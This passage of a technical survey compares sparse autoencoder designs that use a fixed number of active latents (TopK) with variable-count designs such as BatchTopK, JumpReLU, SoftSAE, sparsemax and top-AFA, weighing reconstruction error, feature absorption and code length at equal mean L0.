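This term is close to zero when the average is well below k and rises steadily when the average is above k. Since it depends only on the average, an extra active latent adds the same amount to the loss whichever token it is on, as it does under BatchTopK. The main difference is that SoftSAE sets the count with a separate network, whereas BatchTopK determines it from the size of the pre-activations.

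Stępień and colleagues consider this an advantage, because several large pre-activations may reflect the same thing. But their network decides only how many latents to keep. The dictionary still takes the largest ones, so it can select a redundant latent, like B in the second section's example of overlapping directions.

With soft weights, a dictionary can also store information in latents whose tiny weights never quite reach zero, so its real count is higher than k̂. To prevent this, Stępień and colleagues freeze the network near the end of training and switch to ordinary TopK with k̂ rounded to a whole number. On Gemma 2 2B, they do this for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps.

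They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 12 of that model. For each target k, the table gives the measured mean L0 and the share of variance explained:

| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40.0 / 0.857 | 38.3 / 0.857 | 36.7 / 0.846 |
| 160 | 160.0 / 0.904 | 150.6 / 0.904 | 152.7 / 0.891 |
| 320 | 320.0 / 0.927 | 302.3 / 0.928 | 302.4 / 0.920 |

At a target of 320, BatchTopK and SoftSAE have nearly identical mean L0, but SoftSAE leaves 8.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 7.2% for BatchTopK. At 160, SoftSAE uses slightly more latents and still has the larger error. The differences are smaller on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. With a target of 100, SoftSAE explains 90.6% of the variance with 104.2 latents, TopK 90.4% with 100, and BatchTopK 91.2% with 108.3.

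In these tests, a learned count did not reconstruct better than a simple threshold. This is not very surprising, because a separate network can at best match a common cut-off when the directions are perpendicular, as the second section explains. The network could help when latents overlap, but it would also have to keep working after the switch from soft to hard selection.

A TopK dictionary with 160 active latents explains 90% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, whereas AdaptiveK explained 74% with an average of 214. The two papers may use different layers, and they evaluate on different tokens. If the TopK figure includes BOS tokens, it is probably inflated, for the reasons in the previous section. Still, AdaptiveK's dictionary, which was trained on 122 batches, seems to explain far less variance than is possible with the same number of active latents.

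### Counting the latents that stand out

In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, the count follows from a different constraint: the values in each code must add up to 1. Their dictionary works like the attention mechanism of a transformer. Each latent gets a score z_i for how well it matches the activation, and a function called sparsemax turns the scores into values:

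f_i = max(0, z_i − τ), with τ set so that Σ_i f_i = 1

Each input has its own τ, which depends on how the scores compare with one another. Sorting the scores from largest to smallest, the top r latents are all active if

(z_(1) − z_(r)) + (z_(2) − z_(r)) + … + (z_(r−1) − z_(r)) < 1

In other words, a latent is active if the differences between its score and each higher score add up to less than 1. Dividing the pre-activations of the three tokens from the second section by five gives their scores. Token 1 has scores of 1.8, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02, so only its first latent is active. Token 2 has scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The differences add up to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for its third latent and 1.2 for its fourth, so three latents are active. Token 3 also has three active latents. An input has more active latents when many of its scores are similar than when one latent dominates.

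The number of active latents depends on the scale of the scores. With the original, undivided scores, the gaps are five times as large and every token has just one active latent. A longer activation vector therefore gets fewer active latents under sparsemax, whereas it gets more with a fixed threshold. Because the values always add up to 1, the reconstruction is a weighted average of the latents' decoder vectors. If an activation doubles in length, the dictionary can't double its values and has to use different latents.

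Wang and colleagues train with the reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty or a target k. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a dictionary of 49,152 latents for CLIP had 24 active latents per sample on average. They then asked whether 24 would also be a good setting for other designs, and retrained TopK and BatchTopK with k = 24 instead of 32. Their test rebuilds each image's representation from the n latents that are most often active for its class, then checks whether CLIP still classifies the image correctly. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on photographs of 101 kinds of food:

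| Dictionary | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 50 | All latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 8.64 | 21.74 | 30.21 | 57.89 | 54.96 |
| TopK, k = 24 | 0.99 | 24.42 | 42.88 | 66.80 | 47.67 |
| BatchTopK, k = 32 | 6.46 | 37.86 | 48.99 | 68.37 | 75.44 |
| BatchTopK, k = 24 | 7.36 | 44.53 | 49.52 | 69.40 | 75.60 |
| Sparsemax | 26.11 | 51.71 | 59.23 | 69.49 | 79.95 |

BatchTopK improves in every column, though by less than one point in three of them. TopK improves in three and gets worse in two, and with a single latent it falls to chance level. Wang and colleagues conclude that sparsemax can estimate the right level of sparsity for other dictionaries. The table covers only two values of k and one data set, so it can't show that 24 is better than, say, 16 or 28. The average of 24 also depends on the requirement that values add up to 1, which only sparsemax has.

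They also trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small. With 12,288 latents, sparsemax had a normalised error of 0.004, compared with 0.010 for TopK and 0.060 for BatchTopK, both with k = 32. They give no L0 for these sparsemax runs, so the results can't be placed on a sparsity–fidelity frontier. If the sparsemax codes had several hundred active latents, a lower error would be expected. The errors also vary erratically with dictionary size. Doubling the sparsemax dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 latents raised its error from 0.005 to 0.038, and doubling it again lowered the error to 0.004.

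### Counting by the length of the vector

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, start from geometry. If an activation is exactly a sum of decoder directions of length one, its squared length is

‖x‖² = Σ_i f_i² + Σ_(i≠j) f_i f_j (d_i · d_j)

When the directions are nearly perpendicular, the second sum is small, so the length of the code is close to the length of the activation. If every active latent also has a value of exactly 1, the sum of f_i² is the number of active latents. An activation with a squared length of 100 would then have about 100 active latents.

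Real latents have values of many sizes, so a squared length of 100 could come from 25 latents with a value of 2 or from one with a value of 10. The length constrains the magnitude of the code but does not determine how many latents are active.

The guarantee behind the approximation is also very weak for real dictionaries. Lee and colleagues prove that the relative error is at most ε(h − 1), where h is the number of latents and ε is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions. With 12,288 latents, this bound guarantees an error within 10% only if ε is below 0.00001. They estimate that 12,288 directions can be arranged in GPT-2's 768 dimensions with an ε of about 0.5, and trained dictionaries often exceed that. The approximation may still hold on average, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

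Their selection rule, top-AFA, turns the relation into a count for each input:

1. Compute the pre-activations and set negative ones to zero.
2. Multiply each by the length of its decoder direction and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Add up the squares one at a time, and stop where the square root of the total is closest to the length of the activation.

A separate term in the training loss, (‖f‖ − ‖x‖)², pushes the two lengths together.

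Although the rule comes from vector length, the count it produces depends only on the direction of the activation vector after the encoder subtracts its offset. The encoder has no other offset, so tripling the length of this vector also triples all the pre-activations and the target, and the rule stops at the same latent.

The rule also tends to keep a large number of latents. If the directions were perpendicular and the pre-activations were the true components, the code would match the activation's length only if it included every nonzero component, however small. TopK and thresholds leave out small components because they contribute little, but matching the length would require including them.

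The experiments fit this. On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with the recommended weight of 1/32 on the length term, top-AFA used 2,037 active latents on average and had a normalised error of 0.000164. BatchTopK had an error of 0.000165 with 1,024 active latents. Both methods used more latents than the activation's 768 dimensions, and 768 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any activation exactly, so these results are little evidence of what sparse dictionaries can do.

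Top-AFA, which Lee and colleagues present as a way to avoid choosing k, has a weight on its length term that affects the number of active latents as strongly as k does. At layer 6, lowering this weight from 1/16 to 1/128 reduced the mean count from 2,344 to 315 and raised the error from 0.000185 to 0.132. TopK with k = 256 had an error of 0.026, about a fifth of top-AFA's error at the lower weight.

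The TopK baselines also raise a question about the sparsemax results. For layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 12,288 latents and k = 32, Lee and colleagues measured a normalised error of 0.082 for TopK, while Wang and colleagues reported 0.010. One possible reason for the difference is that only one of the evaluations included the first token of each text.

### Do these ideas of the right count agree?

The designs already disagree about what should happen when an activation vector gets longer and nothing else changes:

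| Rule | What determines the count | Effect of doubling the activation |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveK | Predicted complexity of the text | Rises or falls, depending on the probe |
| SoftSAE | A learned estimate of where latents reduce error most | Depends on the network |
| Sparsemax | How many scores are close to the highest | Same or lower |
| Top-AFA | How many latents it takes to match the vector's length | Same |
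| JumpReLU or BatchTopK | How many pre-activations are above the cut-off | Same or higher |

(The entries for top-AFA and for the thresholds leave out the encoder's offsets.)

The methods would disagree on BOS tokens. One latent is enough to minimise error, and sparsemax would probably also use very few, because the vector is long. AdaptiveK's probe was not trained on BOS tokens. If the vector were 50 times as long as usual, the predicted score would probably be far outside the range from 0 to 10, and k would be near 20 or near 320, depending only on the score's sign. With values of 1, Lee and colleagues' formula would give an enormous number of latents, but their algorithm would not.

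Complexity can also fail to predict reconstruction error on ordinary text. A standard legal clause scores high on vocabulary and syntax, but if it appears thousands of times in the training data, a dictionary may reconstruct its activations well with a few latents specific to it. The flat results in AdaptiveK's steepness experiment suggest that such mismatches between complexity and error matter, or at least that GPT-4.1-mini's complexity scores are a poor guide to where extra latents reduce the error.

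Stępień and colleagues give intrinsic dimension as the underlying reason to vary the count. They argue that the number of ways activations can vary differs from one region of the data to another, and that the number of latents should follow it. Their experiments don't measure this dimension, so its link to k̂ is untested. Even if the link held, the dimension would be more like a lower limit on the number of latents than a target, because concepts that are always present at the same strength don't add to it.

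Minimising the error doesn't determine how many latents to use overall, because adding more almost always reduces it. When Yao and colleagues raised the upper limit on k from 320 to 640, the average count rose from 214 to 415 and the variance explained from 0.743 to 0.789, with no sign of a natural stopping point. SoftSAE needs a target k for the same reason. Both methods learn how to distribute latents between inputs, but the researcher must choose how many to use overall. Sparsemax does arrive at its own average, but that average is the count that gives the lowest error when the values must add up to 1.

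### Evidence beyond reconstruction

All four papers use reconstruction as their main test, and three of them also test the latents themselves. Stępień and colleagues measured feature absorption, which happens when a latent for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific latent has taken over part of its role. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might be silent on "snake" because the latent for snakes already includes that information. SAEBench measures how often this happens with first letters, and lower is better:

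| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.299 |
| 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.029 |

SoftSAE does better than TopK and BatchTopK at targets of 80 and 320, but Matryoshka, which varies its count only through a threshold, is far ahead at the two lowest targets. One test removes the latents most closely tied to a class and checks whether only that class is affected. On this test, SoftSAE is the best of the four at a target of 320 (0.250, against 0.174 for TopK) and the worst at 80 (0.017, against 0.026). Any benefit for the latents seems limited to codes with many active latents.

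Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has less absorption on Gemma 2 2B than the SAEBench dictionaries, even though those were trained on 2,000 times as much data. Some of this advantage could come from using more latents. AdaptiveK's average count on that model was 214, and in the table, TopK's absorption falls from 0.255 to 0.048 as the count rises.

On the other tests, Yao and colleagues compared AdaptiveK with dictionaries trained on the same small sample. One test, RAVEL, checks whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others, such as making Paris's country Japan while keeping its language French. AdaptiveK scored 0.62 overall, substantially higher than TopK and Matryoshka with similar numbers of active latents. It was also much better at removing a misleading association between gender and profession from a classifier. It was slightly worse than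 Matryoshka on tests that classify texts from only a few latents. As with reconstruction, these comparisons can't show how the designs would rank if trained on enough data.

Wang and colleagues scored how consistently each latent responds to similar images. Sparsemax averaged 0.35, compared with 0.16 for ReLU, 0.12 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for TopK. Unlike a standard dictionary, their design also uses the same concept vectors in the encoder and decoder, so they tested the two changes separately on ImageNet classification. With ten latents per class, adding the shared vectors to a ReLU dictionary raised accuracy from 22% to 24%, while adding sparsemax raised it to 40%. Most of the gain therefore comes from sparsemax, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its varying number of active latents from the effect of its values adding up to 1.

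Chanin's audit, described in the first section, found that few SAEBench metrics could reliably distinguish similar dictionaries, which is a reason for caution about all of these scores. The scores also rate a dictionary as a whole, so they don't show whether it activated the right number of latents on a particular input. A researcher could check that directly on synthetic data, where the number of concepts in each sample is known.

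Stępień and colleagues ran the closest experiment in these papers, using images. SoftSAE gave the lowest counts to pictures of a single object on a plain background, many of them birds, and the highest to crowded scenes and pictures containing text. The researchers then removed parts of pictures with high counts. Covering an area with a black rectangle lowered the count, but blurring it or filling it in to match the background lowered it more. They suggest that the network treats the rectangle's sharp edges as content. The count follows what CLIP encodes about a picture, which can include things a person wouldn't mention when describing it.

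## Is it fair to compare fixed-k and variable-count dictionaries at the same mean L0?

A variable-count dictionary's lower error at a given mean L0 might come partly from being able to use fewer latents on easy tokens and more on hard ones, rather than from having better latents. Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on how large the advantage is and what we want mean L0 to measure.

### Two ways to spend the same budget

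Suppose we know how much squared error two tokens have left with zero to three active latents (the numbers are invented):

| Active latents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on token A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Error on token B | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

With a mean L0 of 2, we have four latents to distribute across tokens A and B. Using two on each gives a total error of 1 + 6 = 7, while using one on A and three on B gives 2 + 4 = 6. Moving a latent from A to B lowers the total error without changing the mean, because A's second latent reduces the error by only 1 and B's third reduces it by 2.

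The second section arrived at a single penalty λ per active latent for perpendicular directions, and a similar condition holds more generally. Let E_t(n) be the error on token t with n active latents. We want the smallest total error for a total of kN latents on N tokens. If each further latent on a token helps no more than the one before it, an allocation is optimal when there is a number λ such that, for every token,

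E_t(n_t − 1) − E_t(n_t) ≥ λ ≥ E_t(n_t) − E_t(n_t + 1)

The last latent on each token reduces the error by at least λ, and one more would reduce it by at most λ. The gain from the last latent is then about equal on all tokens. In the example, any λ between 1 and 2 gives the allocation of one and three latents.

A fixed k is one of the allowed allocations, with n_t = k on every token. So for a given set of directions, the best variable allocation can't have a higher error than the best fixed one. Sometimes the two errors are equal, as in the example with a mean of 1, where one latent on each token gives an error of 10 and no other allocation does better.

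The argument against comparing TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries at equal mean L0 is that TopK must use the same number of latents on every token, while BatchTopK only has to meet an average across the batch. A gap between them therefore reflects both the quality of their directions and BatchTopK's freedom to use more latents on some tokens than on others. Attributing the whole gap to better directions overrates the BatchTopK dictionary.

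### How much is the freedom worth?

A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that each extra latent removes the same small fraction b of the error that remains on a token. The last latents on two tokens then help equally only if the remaining errors are equal, so the best allocation brings every token to the same error. Compared with a fixed count, and as long as the tokens don't differ too much, this lowers the total error by a fraction of about

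saving ≈ (b × s)² / 2

where s is the standard deviation of the per-token count.

We can estimate b from the TopK dictionaries that Stępień and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, which left 14.3% of the variance unexplained at k = 40 and 9.6% at k = 160. If the error falls as a power of k between these points, each extra latent near k = 40 removes about 0.7% of the remaining error. A standard deviation of 15 latents would then reduce the error by about 0.6%, and one of 30 by about 2.3%. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because b comes from separately trained dictionaries, not from one dictionary with more or fewer latents switched on.

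An experiment in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* comes closer to isolating the effect of allocation. It ran the same trained BatchTopK dictionary once with the k largest pre-activations on every token and once with a single threshold that gave k active latents on average. The directions were identical, so only the allocation differed. The fraction of variance explained was 0.0013 higher with the variable count. If this dictionary left about 14% unexplained, as the paper's TopK dictionary did, the gain is about 1% of the remaining error.

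The same change made the TopK dictionary worse: replacing the fixed count with a threshold lowered its variance explained from 0.8577 to 0.8511, which means about 5% more error at the same mean L0. The paper does not consider any of these differences significant. Still, the drop is a reminder that the allocation argument is about the best possible allocation. A threshold finds a good allocation only if pre-activations are comparable across tokens, and TopK doesn't train the encoder to make them comparable, since it only ranks latents within a token.

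### What a latent costs the reader

Defenders of the usual comparison can reply that flexible allocation is a real merit. Some tokens need more description than others, and anyone who uses a BatchTopK dictionary benefits from its lower error. Both kinds of dictionary also meet the agreed constraint, which limits the average number of active latents. Ayonrinde places his designs in the tradition of adaptive computation, in which a network uses more computation on harder inputs within a limit on the total. Similarly, we judge a compressed file by its total length, even though some words in it take more bits than others.

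This reply is sound if the description length of a code adds up latent by latent. The total description length of N tokens is then proportional to N times mean L0, however unevenly the active latents are distributed across tokens. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, call this condition independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together is the sum of the explanations of each one. They argue that a dictionary is interpretable only if this holds, because there are far too many pairs and larger sets of latents for a person to keep in mind.

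A reader may have to look at combinations anyway, for instance to check whether two overlapping latents describe the same concept. If every pair of active latents takes some effort, the effort for a token with n active latents grows as n(n − 1)/2. A token with 32 active latents has 496 pairs. The split dictionary from the first section, with 8 active latents on half the tokens and 56 on the other half, has 28 pairs on some tokens and 1,540 on others, for an average of 784. That is 58% more than the even dictionary at the same mean L0, so for this reader mean L0 understates the effort of reading a variable-count dictionary. People may also give up beyond some number of latents. If someone can make sense of 40 latents but not 56, they can't use half of the split dictionary's codes.

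Another objection is that the allocation favours tokens with long activation vectors, because it minimises total squared error, which grows with the vector's length. Suppose that token A's vector were three times as long but pointed the same way. Its errors would be nine times as large, at 90, 18, 9 and 9 for zero, one, two and three latents. The best allocation of four latents would then be two on each token, for a total error of 15, whereas the earlier allocation of one and three would give 22. Token A would get an extra latent at token B's expense, even though what it represents hasn't changed. A language model rescales each vector before a layer reads it, so a long vector doesn't necessarily matter more to the model. Ayonrinde's dictionaries avoid the problem because he scales all activations to the same length first.

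### TopK against BatchTopK and its relatives

Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK and compared it with TopK by training dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at layer 8 and of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12. On GPT-2 they tried four dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 24,576 latents at k = 32, and k values of 16, 32 and 64 with 12,288 latents. On Gemma they used 16,384 latents and the same three values of k.

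On both models, BatchTopK had a lower normalised error than TopK and raised the language model's loss less, although the caption of the plot across GPT-2 dictionary sizes describes it only as largely better. BatchTopK uses fewer latents on BOS tokens and so has more for other tokens, but this can't explain much of the difference, because at k = 32 and 128 tokens per text it adds at most about a quarter of a latent to each other token.

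Ayonrinde reports a similar advantage for Mutual Choice and Feature Choice. He used layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and dictionaries 4 to 32 times as wide as the activation. On average, 0.8% of the latents were active, or about 25 in the smallest dictionary and 197 in the largest. Both designs recovered more of the language model's loss than TopK at equal sparsity. This is weaker evidence about allocation than the BatchTopK results, because he trained Mutual Choice with an additional loss that brings rarely active latents back into use. Feature Choice's quotas also keep latents in use, so some of the improvement may come from having more working latents.

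Later comparisons found smaller differences. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) studies how many distinct activations a dictionary needs when training can repeat them. It compares TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries with about 32,000 latents, trained on 640 million activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. Between 5 million and all 640 million of these activations were distinct. All three types of dictionary stopped improving at about 40 million distinct activations. There, with k = 32, TopK explained 68.1% of the variance and BatchTopK 68.0%. Stępień and colleagues found a slight advantage for their BatchTopK dictionaries, which explained about as much variance as TopK with 4% to 6% fewer active latents.

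SAEBench is the broadest comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on Gemma 2 2B with the same 500 million tokens in the same order, aiming for six levels of L0 from 20 to 640. With 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, the ranking by loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (a ReLU variant with a penalty that changes during training) and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, but p-annealing and ReLU stayed behind.

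TopK came second in that ranking, ahead of five designs that can vary their count. If variable counts were a large unfair advantage, TopK, the only fixed-count design, should have come near the bottom. How a design trains its directions and thresholds seems to matter more than whether its count can vary. BOS tokens can't explain BatchTopK's first place, because Karvonen and colleagues exclude BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from every evaluation.

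Pooling active latents across layers gave a more favourable result for flexible allocation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trains transcoders, dictionaries that predict a component's output from its input, for many layers of a model together. Its baseline gives every layer the same number of active latents on each token, for a total of 360. Cross-Layer TopK instead chooses the 360 largest across all layers, so one layer can have more than another. Averaged over the layers, the unexplained variance fell from 27.64% to 27.07%, about 2% of the error. In layers 15 to 19, where the baseline left more than 40% unexplained, the reduction was 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The budget went where the error was largest, as expected from the allocation argument, but the overall gain was again small. Every token still has 360 active latents in total, so the count varies between layers but the total does not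 vary between tokens.

### The trouble with matching JumpReLU

Comparisons with JumpReLU have another problem, because researchers must search for the penalty that gives the target L0. Bussmann and colleagues criticise the original JumpReLU experiments for comparing dictionaries with significantly different sparsity levels, since the researchers had picked the closest matches from a sweep. Karvonen and colleagues likewise warn that designs with a sparsity penalty may miss their target L0.

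On GPT-2, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on both squared error and the language model's loss at all three values of k. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower squared error at every k, but it raised the loss less than JumpReLU only at k = 16, and JumpReLU did better on loss at 32 and 64. Both designs can vary the number of active latents per token, so allocation between tokens can't be the reason the two measures rank the dictionaries differently. The different rankings do mean that a dictionary can use its latents well by one measure and not by the other. JumpReLU's separate thresholds might let it keep small activations that matter to the model.

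Large differences in explained variance can be misleading when L0 isn't matched. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, JumpReLU explains 76.3% of the variance, compared with about 68% for the other two designs, but its L0 is about 100 and theirs is 32, so the paper doesn't compare them directly. If error fell with L0 at the rate seen in Stępień and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, a TopK dictionary with 100 active latents would explain about 77%. This is only a rough conversion between two models, but the extra latents seem enough to account for the whole difference.

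An unmatched comparison can still be informative when the design with more active latents performs worse. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the JumpReLU dictionary ended up with 452 active latents instead of the target 360, because the penalty disappears as L0 approaches the target, yet it still left 32.17% of the variance unexplained. However, 41.2% of its latents were dead, compared with about 3% in the TopK designs, so the result reflects dead latents at least as much as the use of thresholds.

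BatchTopK doesn't hit its target exactly either once a threshold replaces the batch selection. Delisle and Tan measured mean L0s between 63.0 and 64.6 for their standard BatchTopK dictionaries on eight models, all with k = 64. At the rate used above, a 1.5% difference in L0 changes the error by about 0.4%, which is close to the 0.6% that flexible allocation might save. With gaps this small, a comparison at the nominal k could hide a real advantage or produce a false one. *Cross-Layer TopK* also found that the threshold for its BatchTopK variant was systematically too high, most severely for rare latents, so the variant activated fewer latents at inference than in training.

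Other differences between training recipes can outweigh the selection rule. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures how much removing a latent degrades the language model. In a comparison between models, removing TopK latents did more damage than removing JumpReLU latents. In a controlled comparison on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 18,000 latents, the order reversed, though the effect was small. The L0 values differed here too, at 25 to 100 for TopK and 14, 26 and 95 for JumpReLU. A latent that shares its token with fewer others probably carries more of the reconstruction, which may have added to the damage from removing it. Two JumpReLU dictionaries trained with different recipes differed much more clearly, with a median degradation of 0.51 for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for the other, on a logarithmic scale.

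### When the better reconstruction has the worse latents

All of these comparisons judge dictionaries by error, which can favour blended latents, as mentioned in the first section. In one test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the toy data had 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on an average input. They trained a dictionary with an L0 of 5 and built another by hand with exactly the right directions, also limited to 5 active latents. The trained dictionary had blended latents but a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one.

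A smaller case in their proof shows why. It has two perpendicular concepts of size 1. The first occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Only one latent may be active at a time. A latent that points along the first concept reconstructs it perfectly but misses the second whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.4. A latent that mixes the two in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4 is slightly wrong on both kinds of input, but its average error is only 0.154, so training favors it.

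Blending gives a latent a positive component of concepts that tend to appear with its own concept, and a negative component of concepts that tend to be absent when its own is present. In the trained toy dictionaries, an L0 below the true value affected every latent, while an L0 of 18, above the true value, left many latents correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries but not TopK. They expect their results to carry over to TopK because it differs from BatchTopK only in selecting latents per input instead of per batch. Their theorem suggests that this difference could matter. It shows that, for TopK selection with any number of concepts, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more concepts than k. The result therefore depends on the number of concepts on each input, not the average.

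The five-concept toy model from the first section has a true L0 of 2. If its concepts were independent, 32% of inputs would have three or more concepts and 34% would have one or none. A TopK dictionary with k = 2 would have too few active latents for the 32%, even though its k equals the true average. BatchTopK could activate fewer latents on the simpler inputs and more on the others. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, where some of the concepts were correlated, BatchTopK learned all five directions at an L0 of 2 and began to blend them at 1.8.

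If TopK blends latents at an L0 where BatchTopK doesn't, comparing them at equal mean L0 exposes a weakness of the fixed count, which error alone would understate. This prediction still needs to be tested. The theorem assumes a dictionary without offsets and with the same weights in the encoder and decoder. In the experiments, the dictionaries had offsets and blending disappeared when the concepts were uncorrelated, so a trained TopK dictionary may have a weaker tendency to blend latents than the theorem implies. A fixed-k dictionary could also avoid blending by using a larger k. With k = 4, only 1% of inputs in the five-concept model would have more than four concepts, and the dictionary could leave unneeded places empty on the rest.

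The two kinds of dictionary may thus work best at different values of mean L0. There is some evidence that the best L0 differs even among variable-count designs. To find the right L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when latents share blended components. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this measure is lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, so at any single L0 at least one of them is away from its minimum. The minima are shallow, and the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is much too low than at finding an exact optimum.

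Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well small sets of latents identify labelled concepts on more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200 on both layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. Most published comparisons use a lower L0. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, compared designs at 16, 32 and 64. In SAEBench, the designs differ clearly in reconstruction only below an L0 of 100. If the toy results carry over, a lower error in that range is least reliable as a sign of better latents.

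Matching mean L0 also doesn't ensure that individual latents have suitable densities, as seemed to be the case for the BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 750 in the second section, where they were unsuitable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU's thresholds spread further apart as L0 rises, which fits their explanation that each latent needs its own threshold. So at a high L0, comparing JumpReLU with BatchTopK partly tests whether latents should share a threshold, while comparing TopK with BatchTopK doesn't test this.

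Besides the Matryoshka results in the first section, SAEBench has other cases in which a ranking by reconstruction doesn't hold on other tests. ReLU dictionaries had the lowest loss recovered, but with an L0 above 200 they were the best at identifying a concept from a single latent. The p-annealing dictionaries had less feature absorption than Gated ones but recovered less of the loss. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test interpretability, but expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar.

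### Comparing dictionaries by code length

Another way to test for fairness is to replace the number of active latents with the number of bits needed to write the code down. A code has to name the active latents and give their values. Naming n latents out of F takes

log₂ [F! / (n! (F − n)!)] bits

The following figures are calculated with this formula and don't come from a published source. With 16,384 latents, naming 32 active ones takes about 330 bits. Naming 8 takes about 97 bits and naming 56 takes about 535, so a dictionary that uses 8 on half the tokens and 56 on the other half needs about 316 bits on average. The uneven dictionary needs slightly fewer bits because each additional latent on a token takes fewer bits to name than the one before.

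Unlike a fixed-k code, a variable-count code must also include the number of active latents. This takes one bit if the number is always either 8 or 56. If it follows a bell curve around 32 with a standard deviation of 5.7, it takes about 4.5 bits. Identifying which latents are active then takes only 0.7 fewer bits on average than with a fixed count, so the whole code is almost 4 bits longer. With a standard deviation of 15, the reduction nearly offsets the bits needed for the count.

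The values take the same number of bits in both cases, because there are equally many of them. At 7 bits each, they add 224 bits, for a total of about 554 bits per token with a fixed k of 32. One more active latent would add about 16 bits. In these examples, stating the count therefore takes at most about as many bits as a quarter of a latent, which is less than 1% of the mean L0. Measured in bits, comparing the two kinds of dictionary at equal mean L0 is very nearly fair.

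Ayonrinde and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a simpler route, though this isn't the question they ask. They use an upper bound on the length of a code, where B is the number of bits per value and D the number of latents:

description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

With 32 active latents, 7 bits per value and 16,384 latents, the bound is 672 bits. It exceeds 554 because it includes bits for the order of the names, which carries no information. The bound is proportional to L0, so its average depends only on mean L0 and not on how the counts vary. In the paper's example, a GPT-2 dictionary with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

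They also consider a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and give its length as 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006, since it adds the 7 bits for the value to the roughly 1,999 bits for the name, while the published figure appears to multiply them. The corrected length is still more than 1,405 bits, so their argument still shows that a dictionary with an L0 of 1 can have a longer description than one with an L0 of 65.

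Latent densities affect code length much more than a varying count does, and mean L0 misses this difference. For latents that are active independently, Ayonrinde and colleagues' more exact measure adds up the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to state whether it is active and with what value. If all 16,384 latents have the same density and mean L0 is 32, naming the active latents takes about 334 bits per token, not counting their values. If 16 latents are active on every token and the rest share the other 16 places, as in the first section's example, it takes about 183 bits, because a latent that is always active doesn't need to be named. A design that learns more dense latents therefore has shorter codes at the same mean L0.

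A lower mean L0 can come with a longer description. Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with two concepts, A and B, that a dictionary can represent either with one latent each or with three latents that never overlap: A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-latent version always has a lower L0. If each concept is present on 10% of tokens, independently of the other, the three-latent version lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If each were still present on 10% of tokens but they occurred together on 8%, it would shorten the description from 0.938 to 0.685 bits. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, they compared dictionaries with equal error. The sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits and the densest had latents for small fragments, but the shortest description came from a dictionary in between, with latents for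 pen strokes.

These comparisons hold the error constant and look for the shortest code, whereas a frontier plot is usually read at constant L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose an L0 for a given dictionary width, because dictionaries with the same width and different L0 don't have the same error. This matters less for comparing TopK with BatchTopK, since both can reach the same error at slightly different L0.

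The results of Stępień and colleagues include one such pair. On Gemma 2 2B, a TopK dictionary with 160 active latents and a BatchTopK dictionary with 150.6 both explained 90.4% of the variance. At 7 bits per value, the TopK code takes about 2,413 bits per token. The BatchTopK code uses about 129 fewer bits because it has 9.4 fewer active latents, and it needs at most a few extra bits to encode how many are active. It is therefore about 5% shorter for the same error. Because both explained-variance scores are rounded to three decimals, the true difference could be a few percentage points larger or smaller.

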